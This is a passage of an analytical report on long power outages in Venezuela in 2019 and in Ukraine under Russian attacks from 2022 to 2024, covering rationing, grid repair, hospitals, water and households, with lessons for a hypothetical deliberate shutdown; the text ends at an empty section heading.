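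In Maracaibo, looters wrecked hundreds of shops within a week, sooner than the Lloyd's scenario had predicted for a much richer country. Nothing similar happened in Puerto Rico, so a long outage alone is not enough to cause mass looting. The main differences were probably Maracaibo's poverty, lack of outside help and absence of police, though the evidence can't separate their effects. A government can address the last two before a deliberate shutdown, but it would need enough officers for every large city at once.

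### Water, dollars and emigration

People in Caracas queued at mountain streams on the edge of the city and collected water from the Guaire, a river that serves as an open sewer. Some waited at drains to catch water released from the reservoirs before it mixed with sewage. A doctor at the city's University Hospital reported more diarrhoea, typhoid and hepatitis A. Soldiers took control of the few places where tanker trucks could load clean water, and Crisis Group reports that only people with the right connections benefited.

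Payment was harder than in Puerto Rico because inflation had made Venezuelan banknotes almost worthless. Most people had relied on cards before the blackout, and when the card terminals stopped working, US dollars became the main currency. OHCHR put the minimum wage in April 2019 at $7 a month.

| Item | Price in dollars | In months of minimum wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A carton of eggs | 4 | 0.6 |
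| Ice to keep insulin cold | 20 | 3 |
| A tanker truck of water | 150 | 21 |

Only people with savings or relatives abroad could pay these prices. Many shops kept using dollars after the power returned, and soon about 30% of the country's transactions were in dollars.

Emigration had begun long before the blackouts, but they gave people in Zulia, which borders Colombia, another reason to leave. Buada (2019) lists displacement and forced migration among the consequences of the blackouts. Nobody has measured how many people left because of the blackouts rather than hunger or inflation.

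### Rationing in Zulia

The rationing plan that followed Maduro's announcement covered 20 states but not Caracas. Zulia did worst, because it is at the far end of the lines from Guri and its own plants were running at about 15% of capacity.

Zulia's governor, Omar Prieto, said the state would have power for four to six hours a day. He admitted that only about 30% of the areas on the east and west shores of Lake Maracaibo had any supply, and that it was unstable. A household without power for 18 to 20 hours a day lost more hours in one week of rationing than it had in a 120-hour blackout. On 9 April Prieto announced that outages would be limited to 12 hours a day.

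These outages were scheduled in name only. Residents told Alvarenga that they did not know when the power would come on. Power at unpredictable hours is much less useful than power on a fixed timetable, because families can't plan when to fill their tanks or cook, and clinics can't plan when to refuel. In Maracaibo the power often came on when there was no water to pump, since 90% of the city had none from 27 March. Rubén Turtulici, who lived in the city, described two weeks without water.

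People slept outside to escape the heat, which exposed them to mosquitoes and robbery. They cooked over firewood because the gas supply had stopped too. Almost no buses ran, so people walked or climbed onto open trucks. The governor told mayors to find unused generators in businesses and public offices and install them in hospitals. Pharmacies still could not take cards, so patients who needed to buy their own medicines often went without.

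### Oil, industry and the cost

The oil industry depended on the public grid because the backup generators at its main processing plants did not work. The plants that upgrade extra-heavy crude for export shut on 7 March, restarted briefly and shut again on 25 March. A Chinese-run plant with some power of its own produced a little more than the others.

Argus cited an internal estimate that oil output in March might be only 500,000 barrels a day, half of February's. Later figures for the March average were higher, at 890,000 to 960,000, with a brief fall to about 600,000. Sanctions had already forced producers to cut back, so the blackouts caused only part of the decline.

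Some industrial damage was permanent. Aluminium smelters need constant power to keep their metal molten, and the blackout damaged equipment at Venalum, the state smelter. The country's largest steelmaker, Sidor, stopped production and did not resume it. Both companies had been struggling for years. An operator planning a deliberate shutdown would have to give such plants time to stop safely.

The Elcano Royal Institute cites early estimates of more than $875 million in losses, and the investment bank Torino Capital estimated $1 billion. Either sum is about $30 per Venezuelan, which was more than four months' pay at the minimum wage. These estimates came out within weeks, so they can't include lasting effects such as closed factories.

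### The grid in 2025 and 2026

The electricity supply was still poor six years later. In March 2025 the government shortened public employees' working hours to save power, citing low reservoirs. Hospitals also remained vulnerable to outages. According to *When the earth shakes on fragile foundations*, a 2026 paper on that year's earthquakes, many could not maintain water, electricity or medical gases for more than 72 hours during one.

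According to ABC Color, the power cuts got worse in 2026, although officials had promised new investment after Maduro left office (*La crisis eléctrica de Venezuela empeora pese a promesas de inversiones*, 2026). La Verdad reported that by September, people in Zulia faced daily rationing of up to six hours, and faults on local lines could leave a neighbourhood without power for days (*Apagones empeoran en el Zulia y otros estados*, 2026). Later that month, a former mayor of Maracaibo complained that many areas had gone more than 12 hours without power (Diaz, *Rafael Ramírez denuncia “noche de terror en el Zulia” por racionamiento*, 2026).

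The Andean states may now be worse off than Zulia. A Bloomberg analysis of satellite images, cited in La Verdad's *Zulianos viven “en presión constante” ante agravamiento de apagones* (2026), found that 15 of the 20 cities whose night lighting had dimmed most in 2026 were in Mérida, Táchira and Trujillo. In Zulia, a baker named Albalis Álvarez described cuts of six or seven hours every day, sometimes twice a day. She had spent her savings on a generator that could run her mixers but not her new display fridge, and on some mornings she kept her children home from school because the heat had stopped them sleeping. Businesses that can't afford a generator tend to close. La Verdad's *Apagones frecuentes y calor extremo golpean la rutina diaria en Maracaibo* (2026) reports that Maracaibo still had cuts of several hours almost every day in early December, during a spell of extreme heat.

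### Why the government survived

In a poll of 1,000 Venezuelan voters in late March and early April 2019, 87.5% rejected the idea that saboteurs had caused the blackouts. Thousands protested in Caracas on 9 March, despite the closed metro and failing telephones, and again at the end of the month. The opposition leader Juan Guaidó, whom about 50 countries recognised as interim president, used the blackouts to argue that Maduro was incapable of governing.

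McCarthy (2019), in *Power outages across Venezuela have left Maduro wobbling*, expected Maduro to face a reckoning for failing to protect the grid. Maduro replaced his electricity minister over the blackouts on 1 April 2019 but remained in power until January 2026, when US forces captured him in Caracas.

The army's loyalty was the most important reason Maduro stayed in power. The high command publicly backed him in the first days, and Crisis Group judged that he would probably stay unless the armed forces changed sides. Russia and China also gave diplomatic support and some financial relief.

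The government also controlled much of the country's food. By its own count, its subsidised food boxes reached 6 million households. Local branches of the ruling party kept the lists of people who received other benefits. People told OHCHR that party members watched recipients' political activities, and some said they had received no food boxes because they did not support the government. Families OHCHR interviewed could buy only about four days' food a month with their income. A blackout that spoiled their refrigerated food would have made them even more dependent on the boxes.

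Protesters took serious risks. An unnamed witness told Alvarenga that police and soldiers in Maracaibo had fired tear gas at a peaceful, mostly elderly crowd. The article also quotes a resident, also unnamed, who said armed government supporters had threatened to shoot people in the neighbourhood if they protested. Emigration probably helped the government too, since many of its angriest opponents had left.

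Griffith and Pape explained people's endurance under bombing partly by hostility towards a foreign enemy. In Venezuela, few people believed in the enemy the government named, but the government survived anyway. Unpopularity alone therefore does not limit how long a government can survive repeated blackouts. But Maduro relied on soldiers, food lists and armed supporters, which an elected government would not have or should not use. Even his government left Caracas out of the rationing, so it probably thought the capital would tolerate only so much.

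## Ukraine, 2022–2024: how a grid under attack was kept running

Russia began systematic attacks on Ukraine's power grid in October 2022, and by mid-2024 the country had about a third of its pre-war generating capacity. Even so, the whole grid collapsed only once in those years, on 23 November 2022. Most of the time, Ukraine rationed electricity. Away from the front, a total loss of supply seldom lasted more than a few days.

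### The grid before the attacks

Ukraine entered the war with far more generating capacity than it needed. *Attacks on Ukraine’s Energy Infrastructure* (2024), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, puts the capacity at 44.1 gigawatts and winter demand at about 26. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) Nuclear plants generated half of the country's electricity, coal 23% and gas 9%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Ukraine's Energy Security and the Coming Winter* (2024).

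The network had spare routes as well as spare plants. *The Staying Power of Ukrainian Lights* (Jermalavičius, Rõigas and colleagues, 2025) explains that the grid's lines run at several voltages and overlap, so operators can often supply a town by another route when a line fails. Firstpost attributes this sturdiness to Soviet design.

Ukraine lost about 18 gigawatts of generating capacity to Russian occupation, a third of it at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe. But demand also fell, because the country lost territory, factories closed and 6.5 million people left. Peak demand in the winter of 2023–24 was 18.5 gigawatts, about 7.5 gigawatts below the pre-war level. This drop eased the shortage more than any repair programme or import deal did.

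### The connection to Europe

Until February 2022, most of Ukraine's grid was synchronised with the grids of Russia and Belarus. Only a small western area, the "Burshtyn Island", was connected to the European system, according to CMS's *Ukrainian energy system joins unified European electricity system ENTSO-E*. Since 2017, engineers had been preparing to connect the rest, and they planned to do it in 2023, according to Swissgrid's *Emergency synchronisation of the power systems in Ukraine and Moldova* (2022).

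Ukraine had just disconnected its grid from those of Russia and Belarus for a planned test when the invasion began, the IEA reports, and it never reconnected. Industrial News reported that on 2 March the grid was running stably on its own, with consumption of 13.9 gigawatts. European operators connected it to their network on 16 March, within weeks of Ukraine's request for an emergency connection.

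The connection let Ukraine draw on a much larger system when a plant failed, and import power once it no longer had a surplus.

### October 2022 to early 2023: attacks on substations

On 10 October 2022 Russia launched 84 missiles, nearly 40 of which hit their targets, according to *On the verge of blackout* (2023), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. Regions in both the east and west lost power. Ukrenergo, the state company that runs the transmission grid, ordered emergency outages, and the government stopped electricity exports the next day, OSW (2022) reported. The disruption lasted less than a day.

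The UN mission counted at least 13 waves of such attacks by the end of February 2023. Most of the missiles targeted high-voltage substations. A power plant is of little use if its electricity can't reach the cities, and a substation's large transformers are hard to hide and take months to build. By April 2023, attacks had damaged 45% of the transformers that link the grid's high-voltage levels.

Estimates of the damage to substations vary. In November 2022 Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, then head of Ukrenergo, said that missiles had hit practically every key substation at least once, according to Ukraine Business News' *The Russians have damaged almost all large thermal and hydroelectric power plants* (2022). A month later the government said that 35% of critical high-voltage facilities had come under fire, and that 70% of those had been attacked more than once. Both statements can be true only if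 Kudrytskyi's "key" substations were a fairly small group.

Many repairs were provisional, so the grid had less in reserve with each attack. OSW notes that later attacks could cause longer outages even when they destroyed less. Four days after the strikes of 16 December, 80% of the region around Kyiv still had no electricity. The outages did not worsen with every attack, however, as the last two of the year did less harm.

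If the attacks were meant to break Ukrainians' will, they failed. In a December 2022 poll cited by OSW, 85% of respondents wanted to fight until Ukraine had regained all its territory, compared with 87% in September. Griffith and Pape would have expected this of a country under foreign attack.

### 23 November 2022, hour by hour

According to Mezha, the grid had come close to collapse on 15 November, but emergency outages prevented a complete blackout. Emergency outages could not prevent one on 23 November.

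Missile strikes on a Wednesday afternoon split the national grid into several pieces. As the frequency fell, automatic protection disconnected every reactor at the Rivne, South Ukraine and Khmelnytskyi plants, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Zaporizhia NPP again lost access to external supplies*. *UN nuclear watchdog* (Gigova, 2022) reported that the Zaporizhzhia plant lost its outside supply at 15:30 and fell back on diesel generators. Its reactors had been shut down since September but still needed power for safety systems.

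Those three plants had been supplying about half of Ukraine's electricity, so losing them brought down much of what remained. Moldova's grid, which is synchronized with Ukraine's, also crashed. Two-thirds of Ukrainian consumers lost power.

By 22:00 the government had opened 2,750 public shelters with heat and electricity, and by 23:00 power was back in Kyiv and 15 regions, an official told the Kyiv Independent. The restoration was only partial. Early the next morning, 70% of Kyiv's consumers still had no electricity, the newspaper reported.

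Engineers joined the pieces into a single grid within 10 to 11 hours of the collapse, probably at around two in the morning. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs a Ukrainian energy research centre, gave this estimate in Media Center Ukraine's *Power Engineers Returned the System to Operation in 10–11 Hours After Blackout* (2022). He credited the automatic protection, which had worked properly and left the plants able to restart quickly.

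The power plants came back in the usual order for a black start, with the nuclear plants last, according to Interfax's *Ukrainian power system gradually recovering after 'emergency shutdowns'*. Interfax-Ukraine's *DTEK announces resumption of operation of its power plants, power grids* reported that DTEK, the largest private energy company, reconnected hospitals and water utilities before most households. DTEK said some of its repair crews worked 48 hours without sleep in rain and snow.

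On the evening of 24 November the grid still could not meet half of the country's needs, according to OSW's *Kremlin energy blackmail. 274th day of the war* (2022). The next morning half of Kyiv's consumers had no power. Later that day the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed that all the nuclear plants had a grid connection again, the Jerusalem Post reported, and supply rose to about 70% of need. Kharchenko expected scheduled outages to resume that night, with 16 to 18 hours of power a day.

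OSW writes that it took a week to restore power to 80% of the consumers who had lost it. If so, about one Ukrainian consumer in eight went more than a week without electricity. That is hard to reconcile with Kharchenko's account. The 80% may instead be the share of demand that the grid could meet.

Ukraine had a single working grid within half a day of a missile attack, whereas Venezuela took a week to recover from a brush fire in 2019. Ukraine had trained staff, more working power plants and working protection systems. A country that still had these at the end of a deliberate shutdown could probably re-form its grid about as quickly, although supplying everyone would take several days longer.

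### March to August 2024: attacks on power plants

Michigan Public (2023) reported that by December 2023 crews had restored the grid to 90–95% of its pre-war state. This can only refer to lines and substations, because Ukraine could generate just 17.8 gigawatts that winter, 40% of what it could generate before the war. Imports covered the small shortfall at peak demand.

On 22 March 2024 Russia launched 88 missiles and 63 drones in two hours, cutting off electricity to about 1.5 million people. The UN mission counted eight more waves of attacks by the end of August: one later in March, two in April, one in May, three in June and one in late August.

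| | October 2022 to February 2023 | March to August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waves of attacks | at least 13 | 9 |
| Change in targets | Mostly substations | Many more power plants |
| Main damage | 45% of the largest transformers | About 9 gigawatts of generating capacity |
| Main constraint afterwards | Moving power around the country | Generating enough of it |

Russia still attacked the network more often than the plants. The mission recorded 36 strikes on plants in 2024 and at least 101 on transmission and distribution. But the strikes on plants did more lasting harm. By June, 73% of the generating units at Ukraine's thermal plants, which burn coal or gas, were out of action, along with 20 hydroelectric units.

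The 9 gigawatts lost were about half of the previous winter's peak demand. Ukraine imposed scheduled outages across the country from May. The wave of attacks on 26 August cut off about 8 million households without warning and caused Kyiv's first unscheduled blackout since November 2022. The attacks resumed in the autumn, and on one day in November more than a million people lost power, according to UN News' *UN rights office urges Russia to cease attacks on Ukraine’s energy grid*.

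### Why plants are harder to replace than lines

Operators can usually route power around a broken line or substation, but rerouting can't replace the output of a lost power plant. Plants can also take much longer to repair. After one attack in 2024, a DTEK team needed 12 hours to restore full power at a small substation, Nordot reported. Energy executives told the UN mission that some of the equipment destroyed at power plants would take a year or more to make and install.

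A plant is also easy to hit again. The mission describes one that took a year to resume partial operation after the 2022–23 attacks. Missiles hit it in 2024, workers partly restored it, and a few weeks later more missiles stopped it completely. Jermalavičius and colleagues cite a company that had restarted its thermal plants from nothing 41 times by August 2024.

Losing thermal and hydroelectric plants made the shortage worse because these plants can raise their output for the evening peak. Most of Ukraine's remaining capacity was nuclear, which usually runs at a steady level and could do little to help meet the peaks.

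### How a shortfall becomes hours without power

Ukrenergo limits how much electricity each region may use. Regional distribution companies work with local authorities to turn the limit into an hourly schedule of outages for groups of customers. Officials describe the severity of the cuts by the number of groups off at once, as in a notice from Ukraine's Ministry of Energy of "up to two and a half rotation stages". As in Britain's planned rota, the share of groups off at once equals the share of the day each group spends without power, so two and a half groups out of six would mean ten hours a day.

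The national arithmetic is similar. If the shortfall lasts all day and everyone shares it equally, then:

hours off per day = 24 × shortfall ÷ demand

Operators protect critical users from power cuts, so everyone else has to absorb those users' share. If protected users account for half of demand, the others lose power for twice as long as they would if everyone shared the cuts equally.

| Case | Shortfall (gigawatts) | Demand (gigawatts) | Hours off, nobody protected | Hours off, half of demand protected |
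| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst gap in summer 2024 | 2.3 | 12 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Milder forecast for winter 2024–25 | 3 | 18.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Worse forecast for winter 2024–25 | 6 | 18.5 | 7.8 | 15.6 |

Experts told the UN mission to expect 4 to 18 hours without power a day that winter. A shortfall of 3 gigawatts would lead to about 4 hours if no customers were exempt from cuts. Reaching 18 hours would require a shortfall of 6 gigawatts with about 57% of demand exempt.

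The formula overestimates the outages if the shortfall lasts only for the morning and evening peaks. It underestimates them where damaged lines can't deliver a region's share, or where people use more power when it returns, to charge batteries and do washing. In the summer of 2024, parts of the country, including Kyiv, had outages of 12 hours a day or more, and the worst-affected regions had power for only a few hours a day.

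The winter was milder than the forecasts assumed. Peak demand reached only 16.5 gigawatts, according to The Insider. With the same supply, that would reduce a 6-gigawatt shortfall to 4 gigawatts. If outages were shared equally, each customer would be without power for 5.8 hours a day instead of 7.8.

If a strike causes a power shortage too suddenly for scheduled outages to cover, Ukrenergo's dispatchers order emergency outages and the timetable no longer applies. The UN mission's experts thought that a few hours of scheduled outages would be tolerable, but that long emergency outages in winter would cause severe harm.

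### Rationing compared with total loss

Between 10 October and 31 December 2022, the average Ukrainian household spent a total of five weeks without electricity, according to a UN estimate based on Ukrenergo's data. That averages about ten hours a day. The total, 840 hours, is more than a third of the average in Puerto Rico, but Puerto Rican households mostly went without power continuously for weeks or months, while a typical Ukrainian household had power for part of almost every day.

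Supply varied widely around this average. Near the front, shelling left hundreds of thousands of consumers without power on any given day, and crews often could not reach the damage safely. Elsewhere, hospitals, waterworks and homes could usually plan around some hours of supply. Ukraine is therefore good evidence of how a large country lives with rationing, but much weaker evidence of how it would cope with weeks of total loss. A deliberate shutdown that left each area a few hours of power a day would resemble Ukraine's experience far more than a total shutdown would.

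### Imports and lower demand

In January 2023 Ukraine and Moldova together could import only 0.6 to 0.7 gigawatts from the European Union. The limit rose to 1.7 gigawatts that November, and by December 2024 Ukraine could import up to 2.2. If demand were 18.5 gigawatts, importing 2.2 would give every household almost three more hours of power a day.

In July 2024, part of Ukraine's import capacity stood idle while some consumers had outages of up to 12 hours a day. Jermalavičius and colleagues think restrictions imposed by neighbouring countries may partly explain this. More generally, they say, Ukraine's regulator capped electricity prices, which made imports unprofitable when power cost more abroad. From August 2024, Ukraine exempted companies from outage schedules if they imported at least 80% of the electricity they used.

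Saving electricity was often cheaper than buying it. The IEA reports that an EU-funded programme to replace old light bulbs with LEDs reduced demand by as much as 1 gigawatt, more than half of Ukraine's electricity import limit at the time.

### Transformers and repair crews

Power companies had stockpiled spare parts before the invasion, but not enough. Large transformers are custom-built for particular sites, so Ukraine relied on temporary repairs and whatever other countries could spare. In late November 2022 the United States announced $53 million of transformers, generators and parts, according to MPR News' *In an ongoing race, Ukraine tries to repair faster than Russia bombs* (2022). An official at a Ukrainian electricity company said equipment for high-voltage lines was already getting hard to find.

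By the end of 2024 an international fund had delivered repair equipment and materials worth more than €1 billion. The deliveries included over 6,000 tonnes of equipment, from large transformers to small spare parts. Donors did not always send what Ukraine needed most, because some offered only transformers and others only equipment for renewable energy. Ukrainian engineers often had to adapt foreign equipment to fit their grid.

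Jermalavičius and colleagues think the repair crews mattered as much as the equipment. Ukraine's grid companies had kept their crews on the payroll while much of the industry was outsourcing repairs. The government exempted some of these workers from military service, and regional companies routinely lent each other crews. In Puerto Rico, by contrast, the power company waited six weeks to ask other utilities for help.

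Crews had to wait for clearance before entering a bombed site. Missiles and mines killed dozens of energy workers in the first winter. According to Fairley (2026), in *The Man Who Kept Ukraine Warm*, Oleksiy Brecht did more than anyone else to keep the transmission grid working. He died by electrocution in January 2026.

### Sandbags, concrete and air defence

From late 2022 Ukraine protected its substations at three levels. Sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with stone or earth) stop flying debris. Concrete shelters are meant to withstand a direct hit by a drone or a near miss by a missile. The third level, meant to survive a direct missile hit, requires burying equipment or building massive shelters, which is very slow and expensive.

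Ukrenergo had completed the first two levels at its main substations by the end of 2023. Kudrytskyi said these had at least halved the effects of attacks. This is plausible, but Ukrenergo was judging its own work, and he lost his job in September 2024 as the state of the grid became a political issue, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *With Russia targeting Ukraine’s power grid, ‘everyone is an electrician now’*.

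A turbine hall is much harder to enclose than a transformer, so its main protection is air defence, which the IEA called by far the most important measure. Ukraine used missile batteries, mobile teams with guns and a network of microphones to detect approaching drones. It also jammed drones' navigation. On 5 September 2024, 15 of 78 drones went off course, and on 13 October 36 of 68 did. Jermalavičius and colleagues take the increase as a sign of progress, but two nights are too few to establish a trend.

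Ukraine never had enough air defence to cover everything. Its nuclear plants were the only energy sites it could fully protect, according to The Insider, and each air-defence battery that guarded a power plant could not be used at the front.

### Small generators

Ukrainians imported about 470,000 generators in November and December 2022, more than twice as many as in the previous ten months. In a business survey that December, 86% of companies had bought a generator. Electricity from generators cost several times as much as grid power, so they were useful mainly during outages.

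The government also wanted many small power plants in place of a few large ones, because losing a 10-megawatt unit to a missile matters much less than losing a 300-megawatt turbine. It encouraged gas turbines of 5 to 40 megawatts and cogeneration plants, which produce both electricity and heat. By September 2024, 83 cogeneration plants were running and another 82 had arrived but were not yet connected.

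The main obstacle was a shortage of people to install and run the equipment. Many towns and small firms lacked the expertise, and only about a fifth of apartment buildings had an owners' association that could apply for funding. Still, consumers had installed almost 1.5 gigawatts of solar panels by early 2024.

These small plants could not replace the capacity that Russia destroyed, and many homes lost heating as well as power in the winter of 2025–26. Small plants would also complicate a deliberate shutdown. A grid operator can cut off a city by opening switches at a few substations, but it can't turn off generators in basements or batteries connected to solar panels.

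## Ukraine, 2022–2024: hospitals, water and households on scheduled power

Away from the front, most Ukrainians had electricity for part of almost every day in these years. That was usually enough to keep hospitals open and taps running, though service was often poor. Nobody has published an estimate of excess deaths from the outages. The war and the departure of millions of people make the expected number of deaths even harder to work out than in Puerto Rico, so the evidence on health comes mostly from surveys.

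### What health workers reported

Al-Nahhas, Green and colleagues surveyed health workers online in the summer of 2024 for the human rights groups Physicians for Human Rights and Truth Hounds (*Health Care in the Dark*, 2024). Of the 2,261 respondents whose replies they analysed, 92.3% had experienced power cuts at work because of attacks on the energy system, and about a quarter of those had them every day. Most said their longest outage had lasted between an hour and a day.

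| Effect of the outages | Share of respondents reporting it |
| --- | --- |
| Trouble reaching electronic health records | 42.6% |
| Communications disrupted | 35.7% |
| Water supply disrupted | 21.5% |
| Heating or ventilation disrupted | 19.0% |
| Lifts stopped | 16.5% |
| Medicines badly stored or spoiled | 13.8% |
| Planned surgery delayed | 8.4% |
| Life-support equipment failed | 1.8% |
| Operation interrupted | 1.7% |
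| Dialysis disrupted | 0.5% |

Backup power probably explains much of this order, because hospitals connect ventilators and operating theatres to a generator before lifts or office computers. About 78% of respondents said backup power was always available, and 17% said it was partly available. That is much better than in Venezuela, where about half the large hospitals had working generators. But 41% reported delays of an hour to several days in starting the backup.

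Respondents also reported 36 permanent injuries and 20 deaths that they attributed to outages. Lack of oxygen accounted for 11 of the injuries and 7 of the deaths. When a ventilator stops, staff have to pump air into the patient's lungs by hand, which is hard to do well for long. Of the other 13 deaths, respondents attributed four to late medical procedures, four to other failures of life-saving equipment, three to late surgery and two to missed dialysis.

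### What the survey can show

Those 20 reports cannot be scaled up to a national death toll because the researchers recruited volunteers through professional networks. They flagged cases where several reports came from one hospital, but they did not verify any death. Respondents had to remember up to two and a half years of war and judge whether a very ill patient would have lived with steady power. Both groups also want prosecutions for the attacks, which may have influenced who replied. The survey could also miss many deaths, since hospital staff may never hear of someone who dies at home when an oxygen machine stops.

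The Ukrainian survey is better evidence of how outages harm patients and which failures are common. In Venezuela, doctors at 40 hospitals linked 21 deaths to the first 80 hours of the March 2019 blackout, about as many as the Ukrainian respondents reported for the whole war. The two counts used very different methods, but Ukraine's generators and rationing probably explain part of the difference.

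The number of medical procedures nationwide fell by 15.7% from May to June 2024, just after countrywide scheduled outages began. Al-Nahhas and colleagues link the fall to the attacks on energy. It could be partly seasonal, and comparing it with the change between the same months in peaceful years would help show whether it was.

### Hospitals outside the protected list

A hospital's power supply depended partly on whether officials had listed it as critical. The Mariupol Regional Intensive Care Hospital moved to Kyiv in 2022, after Russian forces occupied its buildings, and reopened on one floor of a private medical centre. It was not on the list, so it had outages like any other customer. In the summer of 2024 its generator failed. An anaesthetist there, Olena Lazarieva, told researchers that the power was sometimes on for only 40 minutes of a 16-hour shift. The hospital sent heart patients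 to other clinics if they could not wait.

When a maternity hospital in Zaporizhzhia had one weak generator, its surgeons worked by torchlight, and operations that normally took an hour took about three.

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine reports that hospital generators usually do not power the lifts. One older woman could not get to a third-floor operating theatre until the electricity returned hours later. A district hospital in Dnipro moved its patients elsewhere during a three-day outage. A government planning a deliberate shutdown would therefore have to check that its list of critical loads includes recently moved or improvised clinics, and test every generator under full load.

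### Illness in cold homes, winter 2022–2023

*Machine learning reveals drivers of cold-related illness during energy infrastructure attacks* (Marvi, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,311 households across 24 regions. A survey company questioned one adult in each household online in April and May 2023, using quotas to make the sample resemble the population. About 75% of participants reported respiratory infections, and 3.8% reported cold injuries such as frostbite and hypothermia. Among older adults, the rate of cold injuries was 10%.

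The figure for infections is weak evidence of harm from the outages. It includes coughs, sneezes and sore throats, which most households have in any winter, and there is no figure from an earlier winter to compare it with. Cold injuries are a better sign of harm, since they should be rare indoors. But respondents diagnosed themselves, and some injuries may have happened outdoors.

Older people were most at risk of cold injury, and rates were higher in areas under Russian control. Larger households had more infections, perhaps because families had taken in relatives or refugees. Infections were also more common among older people who worried about money. The survey probably missed some of the people in most danger, because its respondents were 72 or younger and had internet access.

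*Winter's Toll* (2025), an earlier version of the study, gives reasons to doubt the finer rankings of risk. The researchers trained statistical models to predict which households with older people would have a cold injury. The most sensitive model found only about a quarter of the cases. Always predicting "no injury" would have been about as accurate as any of the models, or more accurate. The models' reported accuracy also implies that about 23% of these households had a cold injury, more than twice the rate in the text.

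*The Paradox of Preparedness*, another analysis of the same survey, looked at which preparations helped. Among older adults, the strongest predictor of cold injury was not having repaired their homes. Insulation, new windows and the method of heating also mattered. This is physically plausible because a sealed room stays warm longer when the radiators go cold. However, people who could repair their homes may also have had more money or lived further from the fighting. The survey produced about 140 variables, and if the analysts tested them all, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about four times in ten.

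Later evidence also suggests that cold homes were common. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, found that one family in five reported health problems linked to low indoor temperatures (cited in UN News, 2025).

### Water and sewage

Most Ukrainian water utilities did not have enough backup power for a long outage. According to the UN mission, they would supply firefighters, food manufacturers and district heating first, and give households water at set hours and at lower pressure. Upper-floor flats need an extra pump in the building, so without a generator they lost water and working toilets whenever the power went off.

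People usually boiled doubtful water to make it safe, but many cook with electricity. A Kharkiv resident told REACH this, describing queues at wells whose water people had been told to boil. The UN mission cites an estimate that the 2024 attacks put 3.7 million people at risk of drinking contaminated water, though far fewer may have fallen ill.

Sewage systems could keep working longer than the water supply, but most of Ukraine's were not prepared for more than three days without power. After that, operators may have to divert sewage away from the treatment plant to protect the equipment, and it can back up into the streets or flow untreated into rivers. Scheduled outages largely avoid this problem if the pumps can clear the backlog while the power is on. In a total shutdown, pumping stations would need generators by the third day at the latest.

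Services were still worst near the front line. In December 2024, 71% of respondents in the Donetsk region said outages had disrupted their drinking water, compared with 31% in the Kharkiv region and 20% in the Kherson region, according to REACH's *Energy Insecurity in Ukraine* (2025).

### People confined to high-rise flats

Many Ukrainians live in tall blocks built in the Soviet period. When power cuts stopped the lifts, people who could not manage the stairs had to stay at home, and some told the UN mission they felt like prisoners. Those who tried to climb risked falls, or heatstroke in the summer of 2024. Social workers carried food and water up by hand. In one region they had serious difficulty getting older and disabled residents out during outages.

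In Puerto Rico, it was unclear whether living in a block of flats raised the risk of death or whether the residents were just older. The Ukrainian interviews describe how the building itself could be dangerous, but they can't show how often people died because of it.

### Lessons on different timetables

About 1.7 million Ukrainian children studied online for all or part of the week because of the war. Rotating outages were especially disruptive for them because classmates in different parts of a city lost power at different times. A school director in Kharkiv said teachers either repeated lessons for children who had missed them or left those children to watch recordings.

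UNICEF estimated in July 2024 that pupils lost between 78 million and 311 million hours of study a month to outages. Divided among the 1.7 million pupils studying online, the higher figure is 183 hours each, more than a month of full-time lessons, so that figure must either include many other pupils or be far too high. The lower figure is 46 hours each, which is plausible if outages lasted half the school day.

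### Why a few hours of power are worth so much

During one period of shortage, an electricity company promised each household two to three hours of power twice a day, according to Macau Daily Times' *Ukraine's 'Invincibility' centers offer refuge, resilience*. That averages five hours, about a fifth of the day, but it preserves much more than a fifth of normal life because people can do many tasks while the power is on and store the results. The hours in the table are rough estimates.

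| Need | Hours of power needed a day | What lasts through the outage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phones, internet and lamps | 2 to 3 | Charge in batteries |
| Water | 1 | Full bottles, buckets and baths |
| Cooking and washing | 1 to 2 | Cooked food, hot water in flasks |
| Food storage | A few, spread through the day | Cold in a closed fridge or freezer |
| Pumping heat in winter | Most of the day | Warmth in the walls, for some hours |
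| Lift | Whenever someone has to go out | Nothing |
| Oxygen machine | Up to 24 | Charge in a large battery |

A household can do the first three tasks at the same time, so five hours is easily enough. The same is true of a town. While the power is on, the water utility refills its tanks, mobile masts recharge their batteries and clinics can shut down their generators to refuel them.

The spacing of the hours also matters. If a household gets five hours of power a day, its longest wait is 19 hours when the power comes in one block and nine and a half when it comes in two equal, evenly spaced blocks. According to official US advice, food stays safe for about four hours in a closed fridge and about two days in a full freezer. Either timetable can spoil milk, but people can freeze bottles of water and use them to cool the fridge. A home oxygen machine that draws 350 watts needs a battery of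 about 3.3 kilowatt-hours to run for nine and a half hours, and twice that for 19.

As in Zulia in 2019, hours of power are much less useful if people do not know when the power will come on. Emergency outages in Ukraine had this drawback.

REACH reports that outages took up 78% of the day across the country in July 2024. This probably means that at least some customers were without power during 78% of hours. Given the shortfall that summer, an average household would have been without power for nearly 19 hours a day only if operators had exempted about three-quarters of demand from the cuts.

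### Who gains least

A few hours of power are least useful to people whose needs can't wait, such as anyone who depends on a breathing machine at home. Al-Nahhas and colleagues cite a Ukrainian charity whose patients spent hours connected to their cars, charging medical devices from the cigarette lighter. Someone who can't use the stairs can go out only while the lift runs, and may not get back before it stops.

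Poorer households also gain less, because storing electricity costs money. In REACH's discussion groups, residents said some people could not afford backup power. Women did most of the cooking and cleaning, and half of those surveyed said the cuts had a major effect on preparing and storing food. A woman who worked while her district had power had to do the housework in the dark.

People in REACH's discussion groups thought they could manage an outage of less than a day but were pessimistic about anything longer. One participant said, "You can't even prepare." A few villages near Lyman, in the east, had been without grid power since 2022. Residents ran generators for short periods, pumped water by hand and heated their homes with firewood. They planted fewer vegetables because they could not water them. Six of the nine people REACH's partner interviewed said they did not want to leave, but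 most of their neighbours had already left, so the interviews show how the most determined or least mobile people coped.

### Warming centres and backup power

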